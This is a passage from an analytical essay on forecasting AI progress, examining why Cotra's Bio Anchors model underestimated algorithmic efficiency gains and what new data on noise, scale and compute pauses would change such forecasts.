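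Rose Hadshar, in an analysis with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's reason for the ceilings: if transformative AI already requires little compute, there is probably less room to reduce the requirement further. This is sensible, but it means that Cotra's most optimistic assumptions about compute came with the most pessimistic ones about algorithms.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander draws on a comparison by John Crox to conclude that Cotra's forecast was close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that efficiency would improve by 30% a year when the measured figure was 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7x and 243x. Crox also updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's and had a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. With Epoch's newer figures for compute and efficiency, the median moved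 to 2030.

Cotra's error came mainly from underestimating how fast algorithmic efficiency was already improving, and only partly from assuming that progress would slow. Her reduction of AlexNet's rate from 1.7x a year to 1.3x accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and 3x, in logarithmic terms. The other 70% comes from using AlexNet as the baseline. Alexander thinks AlexNet was an easy target, so its rate understated progress on harder tasks. Most of the data behind the 3x estimate also predates 2023, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up after she wrote.

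Cotra's rate is also very close to the 1.4x we get by pulling 3x toward the rates of all 53 technologies. A forecaster who used that method in 2020 would have made nearly the same mistake.

This doesn't prove that her discount was wrong. The 3x estimate measures progress at predicting text, and Cotra was asking about an AI system that could transform the economy. Progress toward such a system could be slower than progress on any test. But her forecast did not allow enough for the possibility of faster progress. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research with pointing out that the model treated efficiency and other important inputs as single values, when they should have been ranges. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model,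 and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's estimate of how fast training compute was growing was too high, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published the estimate. This example shows why forecasters shouldn't conclude from Cotra's error alone that they should never discount a fast trend.

### What would change the forecast

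The most useful new data would be a yearly series for one fixed target, measured the same way each time. It would show whether the rate of improvement is falling and provide a measured noise figure to replace the extrapolated one. Hernandez and Brown's rates for image classifiers over three successive periods suggest a noise level K of about 0.3, below the 0.43 that Farmer and Lafond's line predicts. Three periods are far too few to rely on, but if the noise is lower, the discount would be smaller.

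The noise also determines how soon anyone could detect a slowdown. Suppose the rate halved from 1.10 to 0.55. If K follows Farmer and Lafond's curve, about two and a half years of new data would show the change at two standard errors. If K follows their line, ten earlier years of data would be so noisy that detecting the change would take many decades.

Larger experiments could show how much of the gain depends on scale. If researchers trained old and new designs with 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP and found that the Transformer's advantage had stopped growing, there would be less reason to think that efficiency gains depend on larger training runs. If the advantage kept growing as predicted, forecasters would have to lower their efficiency forecasts whenever they lowered their forecasts of training compute. Ho suggests experiments of this kind and better estimates of progress in post-training, which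 would require developers to disclose how much compute they use for post-training.

A pause in compute growth would be an even better test. If training runs stayed the same size for two years and the compute needed for a new capability kept falling 3x a year, better data or new algorithms would have to be responsible, and the case for persistence would be much stronger. If the rate dropped to 1.5x, that would suggest that much of the earlier progress depended on scale. A developer catching up with a rival would not provide the same evidence, because it could copy the rival's methods or distil its model.

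Evidence about data could move the forecast in either direction. If each new batch of expert-written problems or simulated tasks improves models as much as the last one did, gains may continue for years. If developers must spend several times as much for each further improvement, efficiency gains will probably slow when their budgets stop growing, even if nobody has reached a limit.
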